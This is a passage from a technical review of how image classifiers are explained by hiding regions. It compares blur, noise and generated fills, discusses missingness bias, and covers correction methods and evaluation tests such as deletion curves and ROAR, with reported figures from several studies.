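Sturmfels and colleagues then replaced the most important pixels, according to each map, with either the average colour or blur, and measured how quickly the score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred copy did about as well as these two when the test also used blur, apparently because it used the same replacement twice. They wonder whether uniform noise would benefit similarly from a test that used uniform noise. When they instead replaced a box around the centre of each map, all methods did about equally well and only slightly better than a map of random noise. They don't name a best replacement. Their experiment evaluates a gradient method, so it is indirect evidence about covering whole regions.

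Averaging over training images is meant to prevent a map from assigning no importance to one particular colour. The equation above shows that this can fail, because with a linear score, a pixel gets no importance if its value matches that of the same pixel in the average training image. Averaging may still help in a real network, but looking at the individual results is safer.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison on tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, using four attribution methods and five datasets, including card fraud and spam. They replaced the highest-ranked inputs with noise and measured the drop in F1 score, which combines precision and recall. No replacement was best in every case, and uniform noise and the furthest valid input were often no better than random, although uniform noise had done well on photographs.

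Blur and a constant value performed almost identically in these tests on tabular data. Haug and colleagues explain that strong blur evens out the differences between inputs and so approaches a constant. We shouldn't expect the same for photographs. Columns in a table have no natural neighbours, so Haug and colleagues had to average the blur over 1,000 random orderings. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are similar, and a pattern that repeats every 200 pixels keeps 95% of its contrast after a blur with σ = 10 pixels.

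### Fills from a generator

A generative model can fill the hidden region with content that matches the rest of the picture. Chang and colleagues built a search method called FIDO around this idea. It learns a probability of hiding each pixel, draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the hidden regions and runs the classifier. Most of their experiments use the preservation objective.

They compared six fills on a ResNet, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the localisation error and Dabkowski and Gal's crop score (lower is better for both).

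| Fill | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur, σ = 10 | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour with noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of visible neighbours | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE (a simpler generator) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No search: box over the central half | 46.9% | 0.414 |

The strongest generator has by far the best crop score and the worst localisation error. Small regions would explain both results, because they give tight crops that the classifier still recognises but overlap too little with boxes around whole objects. Chang and colleagues prefer the crop score because it doesn't rely on boxes drawn by people. But five of the six fills do worse on it than the fixed central box, so it is hard to base a general ranking on this score. Phang and colleagues, who also used localisation error, found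 no advantage for generated fills over zeros when the classifier was fixed.

Chang and colleagues also hid pixels in order of importance and filled the gaps with the Contextual Attention GAN. The score fell after the fewest pixels were hidden when the maps had been made with the same generator, but that overlap may have favoured those maps. More convincingly, maps made with the other two methods that fill gaps using the surrounding pixels also did better than maps made with blur, noise or the average colour.

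Adding a generator to an existing search can be difficult. A generator needs each pixel marked as either hidden or visible, but the 2017 search produces mask values between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues tried different thresholds for converting these masks, and the localisation error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2%.

#### How well generated fills remove an object

Agarwal and Nguyen tested removal more directly. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of their 1,000 photographs, replaced the bird in four ways and ran an Inception-v3 classifier on the edited images.

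| Replacement for the bird | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original image) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated fill | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blurring the object leaves three times as many photographs recognisable as replacing it with a generated fill. Greying it out leaves only 1.5 times as many, although a ratio of three has also been claimed for grey. Noise leaves fewer recognisable photographs than the generated fill does.

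The lowest figure doesn't necessarily mean the best removal. Grey and noise both hide every pixel of the bird and leave its outline, so the difference between them must come from what they add. A background of reeds or water can also help the classifier identify the bird. If the figure for the generated images is roughly how often the background is enough, noise may fall below it because it disrupts how the classifier processes the rest of the picture, though this table isn't enough to confirm that. The high figure for blur is clear evidence that the bird was often still recognisable.

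They also put the generator into three existing methods. The deletion score improved from 0.200 to 0.177 with the sliding patch and from 0.136 to 0.117 with LIME. These results are more persuasive than results from a test with matching fills, because the deletion score sets pixels to zero, which gives the generator no advantage. In a modified version of the 2017 search, the deletion score improved from 0.153 to 0.131, but the localisation error fell only from 24.4% to 24.0%.

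Generated patches help partly because they disturb the classifier's output less when they cover areas away from the object. A 53-pixel grey patch outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a generated patch. A heatmap made with grey patches can therefore mark a wide area around the object even if the classifier doesn't use that area.

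#### Redrawn and added evidence

A generator may redraw the evidence that the test was supposed to remove, as in the earlier boat example. Suppose the classifier scores 0.9 with a boat and 0.1 without one. If the generator draws a boat in 70% of its fills, the average score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The measured drop is 0.24, although removing the boat would lower the score by 0.8.

A few leftover pixels can trigger this. In one of Lindl and colleagues' examples, the hidden region covered three rose hips but left traces of them along its border. LaMa, a more recent generator, redrew the rose hips from these traces. Widening the hidden region removed the traces, and LaMa then filled the region with background.

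They therefore add a setting that widens every hidden superpixel. On 100 photographs, widening by 3 pixels gave an average crop score of −1.816 (lower is better), compared with −1.766 without widening and −1.625 for ordinary LIME. Widening by 8 pixels worsened the score to −1.692. A wide margin starts to hide neighbouring regions too, so the drop in the classifier's output can no longer be attributed to one superpixel. The improvements are small compared with the variation between photographs.

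Generators can also add evidence. In Agarwal and Nguyen's tests with 50 bird photographs, the generator produced believable backgrounds when they hid the bird, but when they kept the bird and hid the background, as the preservation objective does, it added feathers and beaks to the surroundings. They point out that the generator had not been trained to invent a scene around an object. Chang and colleagues used the same generator for preservation, so some of their small regions may have kept a high score partly because the generator added features such as feathers.

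A generated fill can be less realistic than a plain one. Lindl and colleagues measured the distance between the network features of edited and real photographs, where a lower distance means they are more alike. Photographs filled by LaMa scored 6.7, those filled with LIME's average colours 30.5, and those filled by DeepFill, the generator from Agarwal and Nguyen's study, 56.5.

The two studies disagree about whether generated fills make LIME more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen found that maps from different random samples resembled each other more with generated fills than with grey. Lindl and colleagues repeated each explanation ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, LIME scored 0.889 with average colours, 0.852 with LaMa fills and 0.723 with DeepFill fills. They suggest that a generated fill varies because it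 depends on which other superpixels are hidden, while a superpixel's average colour is always the same. Agarwal and Nguyen instead used one grey for every superpixel, which changes the picture more than using each superpixel's average colour. This could explain why plain LIME looked less stable in their study.

#### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, produce more realistic fills but need more computation. LIME typically needs 1,000 edited images per explanation. Even with LaMa, which isn't a diffusion model, this took Lindl and colleagues about 12 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for plain colours. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone photographs.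 Testing a few chosen objects this way is much more practical than filling thousands of random masks.

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deliberately add new evidence by using Stable Diffusion to fill the marked region with the class that the classifier ranks second. They then check whether the label changes to that class. If it does, new content in the region can change the decision, but this doesn't show that the old content was responsible for the original decision, because a convincing new object might change the label wherever it appeared.

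Their restrictions also show where such fills go wrong. They replace at most half of the picture, because beyond that the model often adds another object. They hide whole patches 16 pixels wide, because the model fills scattered single pixels poorly. They also leave out classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw reliably, which include some of the finely divided classes in ImageNet. The method is therefore hardest to use for telling similar species apart, where knowing which details matter would be especially useful.

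### Varying the blur width and the replacement

No single replacement removes the content of a region without side effects, but the side effects differ. A tester who has already chosen a region can compare several replacements with few extra runs:

1. Replace the whole image in each way and record the score. If the score stays high, as it often does with blur at σ = 10, a small drop for one region is no evidence that the region is irrelevant.
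2. Blur the region at σ = 5, 10, 20 and 40.
3. Fill it with black, grey and white, and with five draws of noise.
4. Widen it by a few pixels, fill it five times with a generator and look at the results. Set aside any fill that redraws the object or adds a new one, and report how many there were.
5. For every run, record the logit, the probability and the average change in the region's pixels.

Steps 2 to 4 take 17 runs of the classifier, compared with 300 steps for the 2017 search.

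*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) mentions an earlier method that aims to reduce artifacts by building a heatmap from many levels of blur. In a removal test, the separate results for each blur width are more useful than their total, because they help show what kind of detail the classifier uses. The widest blur needs some care because, at σ = 40, the centre of a region 60 pixels across takes 75% of its colour from outside, which makes the test similar to filling the region with its surroundings.

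| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The score collapses at σ = 5 | The classifier needs fine detail, such as print or fur |
| The score falls only at σ = 20 or 40 | It relies on larger shapes or on colour |
| The score falls with one colour only | That colour adds evidence for another class |
| The score falls with every colour but not with generated fills | The generator redrew the evidence, or the classifier reacted to the patch |

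The evidence that a region matters is strongest if the score falls with all of these replacements: a wide blur, a black fill, a white fill, and generated fills that contain no trace of the object. The tester should report each change in score separately, because a fall with black and a rise with white can cancel out in an average, as they nearly did for the elephant.

When blurring a region leaves the score unchanged, the size of the pixel changes helps us judge whether the classifier ignores that region. If blurring a patch of sky changes its pixels by only 0.01 on average and the score stays the same, we still don't know whether the classifier uses the sky.

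## How classifiers react to partly erased images

The score can fall in a removal test even when the hidden region contained nothing the classifier relies on. A classifier trained on whole photographs has not been trained to ignore a black square. It processes the square like any other content, and several squares together can resemble an object.

Erasing parts of an image can itself shift a classifier's predictions systematically, an effect that Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. In a photograph of a flatworm, they blacked out the patches that a gradient map ranked highest, then the ones it ranked lowest, then a random selection. A ResNet-50 mislabelled the image each time, as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". "Crossword puzzle" is an understandable label for a picture covered in scattered black squares.

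### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet but left them out of the transformer's input, which works because a transformer labels each patch with its position and accepts any number of patches.

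When half of the patches were removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. The ResNet's labels also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, so lost evidence is unlikely to explain the changes. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the ResNet's new labels had little to do with the original ones. The transformer's new labels were usually related to the original ones, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

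The architecture accounts for part of the difference. A transformer with blacked-out patches also did much better than the ResNet, although leaving the patches out worked even better. The bias appeared in other convolutional networks, with other colours and with superpixels, but it was weaker with very large patches.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a clear sign that the pattern of erased patches matters. They blacked out a growing share of each picture and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all shares. The average was 0.181 when they blacked out patches in random order and 0.340 when they blacked out the most important patches first. If lost content were the only problem, the second order should have lowered accuracy more. They explain that the important patches tend to lie next to each other, and one black block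 looks less like a maze than scattered squares do.

### Measuring the shift in labels

The usual measure compares how often the classifier predicts each class on erased and on clean images:

D = Σ_k q_k · ln(q_k / p_k)

Here p_k is the share of clean images with the label k, and q_k is the share of erased images with that label. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence again, now applied to label counts over many images instead of the class probabilities for one. If a classifier labels clean scans "healthy" and "tumour" equally often, and erased scans 80% "healthy" and 20% "tumour", then

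D = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Jain and colleagues instead reported the entropy of the predicted classes, which is high when predictions are evenly spread. If the clean labels are spread evenly over K classes, D equals ln K minus this entropy, so the two measures agree.

Label changes that cancel out in the totals don't affect D. Suppose erasure changes 20 of 50 "tumour" labels to "healthy" and 20 of 50 "healthy" labels to "tumour". The totals are still 50 and 50, so D is 0, although 40% of the labels changed. D also doesn't measure confidence. If the tumour probability fell from 0.99 to 0.55 on every tumour scan, the labels would stay the same, but any heatmap made from those probabilities would change.

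The measure can also count correct behaviour as bias. If erasure completely hides the tumour in 10 of the 50 tumour scans, a classifier that labels only what is visible will label 60 scans "healthy" and 40 "tumour". That gives D ≈ 0.02 even though the classifier has done nothing wrong. Measuring the share of changed labels separately for erasures that hide the object and erasures that miss it would reveal both problems.

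### What the bias does to heatmaps

Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different colours for the hidden patches and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's maps agreed hardly more than random maps would. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because they left its hidden patches out of the input instead of colouring them.

They then blacked out the patches each map ranked highest and counted how many labels stayed the same. On the ResNet, four maps did about equally well: its own, one from a ResNet trained from a different random start, one from the transformer, and a random one. On the transformer, its own map did best, and blacking out the random map's top patches changed few labels.

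The ResNet result could mean that LIME's maps for that model are no better than random, or that the test cannot distinguish good maps from random ones because black patches change the label wherever they are. Jain and colleagues attribute the result mainly to bias in the test. Both problems probably contribute, since LIME also makes its maps from partly blacked-out images.

They also tried a version of Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask, and it again did no better than random. This is weak evidence against the 2017 method, because their version faded patches to black instead of blurring them, and the test could not separate good maps from random ones.

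### Retraining on erased images

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on partly erased images. Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the patches during training. The retrained ResNet kept its labels much more often as patches were removed, and its LIME map now scored differently from a random one on the test. Retraining made little difference to the transformer.

The benefit of training a classifier on one kind of erasure carries over only partly to other kinds. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained partly on images with grey areas. When they erased random square patches, its average accuracy was 0.723 for grey and 0.651 for black, compared with 0.240 and 0.181 for the ordinary network. When they erased superpixels, the gap between the colours was wider, at 0.687 for grey and 0.498 for black.

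The main objection to retraining, as with ViT Shapley's fine-tuned copy, is that the explanation describes a different model. A retrained network may rely on different evidence from the original, like the classifier that began relying on the jar after training with the spoon hidden. Jain and colleagues accept this objection and consider it a reason to prefer transformers, which don't need retraining.

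The objection no longer applies if the owner deploys the retrained network. Otherwise, the owner could photograph a few scenes with and without an object and run both the original and retrained networks on each pair. These pictures contain no artificial patches, so if the two networks respond differently to the object's absence, the retrained one is a poor substitute for the original.

### Masking inside the network

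Another remedy keeps the trained weights but changes how the network processes the hidden region, for example by leaving patches out of a transformer. Jain and colleagues, however, had to drop a whole patch if any part of it was hidden, and they couldn't use the technique with learned masks, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a counterpart for convolutional networks, called layer masking. At each convolutional or pooling layer, it works as follows:

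1. Set the hidden cells to zero.
2. Fill the hidden cells along the border with the average of their visible neighbours, and continue inwards until the filled strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Run the layer as usual.
4. Mark an output cell as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and pass this new mask to the next layer.

When the network averages each feature over the whole picture at the end, the method divides by the visible share of the picture so that the result keeps its usual size. The output doesn't depend on the hidden content, which is Covert and colleagues' condition for true removal.

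When square patches were removed in random order, layer masking raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy to 0.577. Removing the most important patches first now gave a lower accuracy, 0.484, as it should. Most of the gain comes from the smooth border. Averaged over several ways of dividing and ordering the patches, accuracy was 0.440 with plain grey, 0.450 with layer masking that used zeros at the border, and 0.560 with the full method. Hard edges therefore seem to cause much of the lost accuracy, which supports Fong and Vedaldi's preference for soft masks.

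Layer masking also improved LIME. Balasubramanian and Feizi replaced the 20 top-ranked square patches with grey and measured the remaining accuracy, which is lower when the map is better. Accuracy was 0.701 for maps made with black, 0.609 with grey and 0.334 with layer masking. The result is fairly persuasive because the test used grey, which should have favoured the grey maps.

#### Outlines that give the object away

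Balasubramanian and Feizi also measured how much the network relies on silhouettes, such as a black patch in the shape of sunglasses. They covered each object with a mask that matched its outline, then cut the mask into quarters and moved the quarters to the opposite corners. The rearranged mask hides the same area but doesn't reveal the object's shape. With layer masking, the network had the lowest average accuracy on the exact outlines and the highest on the rearranged masks, so it relied less on the outline than with the other methods.

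The colour of the patch also affected the classification. With black patches, the network often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse.

Layer masking doesn't help every network. An EfficientNet whose training had included grey areas averaged 0.661 accuracy with grey patches and 0.561 with layer masking. Even layer masking can't fully hide an erased object's outline, because the visible pixels stop where the object begins. Like the transformer technique, it also requires access to the network's internal layers.

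### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues, whose brain scan changed from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, leave the network alone and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z for an erased image and computes new ones:

z′ = W·z + b

For a classifier with m classes, W is an m by m table of weights and b is a list of m shifts. MCal fits W and b so that the corrected output for an erased image matches the label the classifier gave the intact image. It minimises the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the corrected probability of that label. The problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local solution that is worse than the best one.

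In their illustration, the classifier gives an erased scan 70% for "healthy" and 30% for "tumour", and the correction changes these to 40% and 60%. The log-odds of "tumour" rise from −0.85 to 0.41, so raising the tumour logit by about 1.25 would produce the same change.

Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of erased patches, because the bias depends on how much of the image is missing. A correction for four classes has only 20 parameters, but one for 1,000 classes has about a million. They warn that large corrections can overfit, and suggest using only the diagonal of the matrix W for these.

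Sridhar and colleagues tested the method with a vision transformer on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, covering up to 15 of 16 patches in black. They report the following values of D, averaged over the fractions of the image erased.

| Treatment | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
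| Masking inside the transformer | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Retraining on erased images | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

Retraining was about 11 times better than MCal on the brain scans, while MCal was three times better on the X-rays and five times better on the tissue images. The comparison favours MCal because it had a separate correction for each share of the image erased, while the retrained network had a single set of weights. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal usually does worse than retraining when it uses one correction for all shares. They also found that longer retraining sometimes reversed the result.

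Temperature scaling provides a rough check on the table. It divides all logits by the same positive number, which can't change the predicted label, so its row should match the first one. The differences are at most 3% and presumably come from random sampling. For one of the table's text benchmarks, however, the two values are 0.189 and 0.781, so at least one is probably wrong.

### Can the correction hide real dependence?

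MCal learns to return the clean label even when the erasure hid the decisive evidence. Suppose a classifier labels 50 clean scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy", and the erasure completely hides the tumour in 25 of the "tumour" scans. The classifier then gives these 25 scans the same logits as the healthy ones, with a tumour probability of 0.02.

MCal's only input is the logits, so it has to treat these 75 scans alike. Twenty-five of them had the clean label "tumour", so the probability that minimises the cross-entropy is 25/75 = 0.33. If the intact tumour scans score 0.99, hiding the tumour now lowers the score by 0.66 instead of 0.97, which means the correction conceals about a third of the classifier's real dependence on the tumour.

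The problem grows when one class is common. If there are 75 tumour scans and 25 healthy ones, and 50 of the tumour scans have their tumour erased, the corrected probability of "tumour" for a scan that shows none is 50/(50 + 25) = 0.67. The label therefore stays "tumour" after the tumour is erased, and anyone who checks only labels will conclude that the tumour didn't matter.

The corrected output estimates what the classifier would probably have predicted for the whole image. This is close to the averaging over likely contents that Covert and colleagues favour, and it has the same drawback as in the boat example. In the table, masking inside the transformer nearly removed the shift on ImageNet but hardly reduced it on the medical images. Some of the remaining shift on the medical images may be a correct response to tumours being hidden, a response that MCal and retraining both learn to override.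 This can't explain all of it, because Sridhar and colleagues found that predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the black patches were kept away from the centre, where tumours are most likely.

Their tests of the resulting heatmaps don't show whether the correction improved the ranking of patches. After the correction, the score fell less both when only the top-ranked patches stayed visible and when those patches were erased. They interpret the first result as a better ranking and the second as greater robustness. But a correction that moves the prediction for every erased image back towards its clean label would produce both results even if the ranking hadn't improved.

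A direct test would use scans on which a radiologist has outlined the tumour. The tester erases the tumour in one copy and an equally large area elsewhere in another, then compares the scores with and without MCal. A good correction should restore the "tumour" label only in the copy that still shows the tumour.

The problem affects some removal tests less than others. A sliding patch hides the same share of the picture at every position, so MCal applies the same correction each time. If there are two classes and the correction only scales and shifts the log-odds between them, the positions keep the same ranking and only the sizes of the drops change. LIME and SHAP combine results from images with different shares erased, so MCal's correction can vary between images and change the rankings.

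### Correcting confidence without changing labels

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, study a related fault, which is that a classifier can be well calibrated on ordinary images but badly calibrated on partly erased ones. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should be correct.

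Their method, ReCalX, applies temperature scaling with a different temperature for each level of erasure. They fitted each temperature to the true labels of 200 validation images, using 10 erased versions of each image. ReCalX can correct overconfidence on erased scans, but because temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, D is unchanged and a scan that erasure wrongly switched from "tumour" to "healthy" is still labelled "healthy".

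Changing the temperature can also lower the score when the classifier didn't respond to the erasure at all. With logits of 4 for the target and 2 for the only other class, the target's probability is 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2. If erasing an irrelevant region leaves both logits unchanged but moves the image into the level with the higher temperature, the corrected score falls by 0.15. The lower score may be a fair estimate of how often the classifier is right at that level, but the drop gives no information about the erased region.

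The theory behind the method is more convincing for whole datasets than for single images. Decker and colleagues prove that calibration error directly reduces the measured contribution of a set of features to a model's performance. For a single explanation, they bound the mean squared error by twice the largest calibration error plus √(8·ln(1/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, the bound is uninformative because the second term alone is 4.9, and the mean squared error between two sets of Shapley values for a probability can never exceed 4.

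The experiments offer better support. On 200 ImageNet photographs, ReCalX made LIME maps more stable under tiny changes to the image. For a vision transformer, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16 when hidden regions were filled with zeros, and from 1.40 to 1.22 when they were blurred. But a stable explanation can still be uninformative, a caveat that also applies to Xue and colleagues' guarantees.

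### The same bias under blur

Most of this research uses black patches, but some experiments have tested blur. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues repeated their main experiment with blurred patches and found that the ResNet still had missingness bias, though less than with a constant colour.

The blur in that experiment was milder than its stated standard deviation of 10 pixels suggests. The filter was only 21 pixels wide, which cut the Gaussian off 10 pixels from its centre and reduced the actual standard deviation to about 5.6 pixels. Stripes with a period of 50 pixels keep 77% of their contrast under this filter, compared with 45% under the full Gaussian. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subjects of completely blurred photographs. The smaller bias may therefore be due to blurred patches looking more natural, or simply to the blur removing less of the image.

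Decker and colleagues compared calibration errors for zeros and blur. The table gives the largest error at any level of erasure, before and after ReCalX.

| Classifier | Zeros | Blur | Zeros, after ReCalX | Blur, after ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

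For three of the four classifiers, the error was about four to seven times smaller with blur. The ResNet50 was the exception, probably because it was badly calibrated before any blurring. A single temperature fitted on intact images lowered its average error under blur from 0.247 to 0.062.

These figures measure confidence, not the shift in labels. None of these studies reports D for blurred images, and in their image tests of MCal, Sridhar and colleagues used only black patches. It is therefore unknown whether MCal would help a blur test or how much dependence it would hide there.

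A tester can measure the bias for one classifier and blur width by blurring regions away from the object in a few hundred photographs and counting how many labels change. That is enough photographs to estimate the share of labels that change, but too few to estimate D when there are 1,000 classes. The higher the share, the weaker a changed label is as evidence that the marked region mattered, as with the random regions used to check the blur rule.

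## Checking whether the marked region is the evidence

Blurring a marked region can lower the score because the region contains the evidence, because the classifier reacts to the blur itself, or because the region is large. The easiest way to distinguish these cases is to run further removal tests on the finished map.

### Removing the region again

As described earlier, simplified versions of the masks that Fong and Vedaldi learned also lowered the score when a constant colour or noise replaced the blur. They tried 20 thresholds for simplifying the masks, from 0 to 0.95, and those between 0.2 and 0.6 tended to cover the part that the mask had marked. To average over 5,000 images, they put each probability p on a common scale:

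p′ = (p − p₀) / (p₀ − p_b)

Here p₀ is the probability for the intact image and p_b is the probability for the fully blurred one. A value of 0 means no effect, and −1 means the same drop as blurring the whole image. Replacing the region with colour or noise can give values below −1, because blur sets the scale for all three replacements. For example, if p₀ is 0.90, p_b is 0.30, and replacing the region with grey lowers the probability to 0.06, the value is −1.4. Values like this can offset values near 0 from other images, so an average near −1 doesn't mean that replacing the region caused a large drop on every image.

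This transfer test doesn't account for the size of the region, so Fong and Vedaldi added a smallest-box test:

1. Rescale a heatmap to values between 0 and 1 and keep the pixels above one of 11 thresholds.
2. Draw the tightest box around those pixels.
3. Blur the box, run GoogLeNet and record the drop on the scale above.
4. Find the smallest box that achieves 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the drop from blurring the whole image.

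At all four levels, the learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average. A plain box contains no swirls or sharp marks, so masks that rely on such artifacts should gain little in this test.

The comparison is partly circular, though, because the learned masks were optimised to minimise GoogLeNet's probability for the class under blur, and the test measures that same probability. The other heatmaps were computed from logits, and the sliding patch used grey squares instead of blur. The learned masks would probably have had an advantage even if they were no better at finding evidence.

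A blur test can also repeat the errors of a blur search. For the classifier that recognises zebras by their pale bodies, which blur hardly changes, the search leaves the body unmarked and the blur test seems to confirm that it is irrelevant. The search can also mark a region that isn't evidence for the class, because a smudge there pushes the classifier towards another class. Blurring that region again will lower the score again. Only a different replacement can reveal these errors, so the transfer to colour and noise is more informative than the smallest-box test, even though it controls less well for size.

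### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion and insertion scores in earlier comparisons grade the whole ranking of pixels instead of one region. Suppose the probability is 0.9 at the start and then 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels disappears, most important first. The area under the deletion curve is

(0.9/2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0/2) / 4 ≈ 0.21

A worse ranking might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, with an area of 0.51. For an insertion curve, a larger area is better.

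Neither area has a natural baseline. An image with an initial probability of 0.4 gets a small deletion area under almost any ranking, and removing random pixels also lowers the score, so results must be compared with those of a random ranking. Agarwal and Nguyen included this comparison when they tested 2,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a scene dataset. They set pixels to zero in 28 equal steps, and lower deletion scores are better.

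| Map | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Sliding patch | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Learned blur mask (2017) | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.192 |

The sliding patch scored barely better than random order on ImageNet and worse on scenes. The learned mask scored better than random on both, but only by 0.014 on scenes. These figures may understate the mask's performance, because Agarwal and Nguyen started its search from random values instead of a central disc.

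Missingness bias lowers the random map's score too, which reduces how far a good map can outperform it. The small gaps therefore don't show that the maps are nearly worthless.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to remove this bias by training a new classifier on the edited images. Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, works as follows:

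1. Use the original classifier to make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images and measure its accuracy on the edited test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A map is better when the new network's accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues made 540 edited datasets, including some that kept the top pixels and replaced the rest. They trained five networks on each dataset, 2,700 in total.

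Their random ranking shows how much of the accuracy drop in an ordinary deletion curve can come from the images being unfamiliar to the network. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, its accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.5% with it. Most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could no longer use it.

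With retrained networks, three common heatmap methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) also did worse than random at every level, and no better than a filter that marks edges without using the classifier. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy gradient maps, did far better than random. The comparison did not include a removal method. The methods' scores hardly differed when the top pixels were kept instead of removed, which suggests that a retrained insertion test would not be very informative.

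#### Information in the data and use by the classifier

ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the images, but the original classifier may not have used the information that disappeared. Suppose it relies only on the spoon to recognise chocolate sauce. A correct map marks only the spoon, but the new network can learn to use the jar, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores worse than one that wrongly marks both objects.

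Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network differs from the original and that redundant evidence can hide an effect. They argue that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier. Their own artificial example shows why this needs care. Each case consists of 16 numbers,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four numbers carry information about z. The random noise η affects all 16. When they removed the 12 uninformative numbers first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

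This result can also be read as showing that ROAR is right about the data but wrong about the original model. The 12 numbers contain the same noise η as the four informative ones, so a linear model can use them to subtract that noise, and a least-squares fit does give them non-zero weights. The original model therefore depends on numbers that carry no information about the label by themselves, and the test without retraining detects this dependence.

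Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can improve its ROAR score by losing all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first pixel. The original map marks whichever pixel the model treats as important. If that is the second pixel, deleting it leaves the label visible, and a retrained network is always right. If the map is replaced with one that always marks the first pixel, deleting that pixel reduces accuracy to 50%, the best possible ROAR result, even though the new map is the same for every model and so carries no information about any of them.

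### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the removed regions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the tester paints it grey. The grey patch is where the object was, so a retrained network can still get every answer right, and the good map appears to have failed. Trained explainers can signal a class through their masks in the same way.

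The effect is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With one kind of map, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the class C, the mask M and the edited image x′,

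I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

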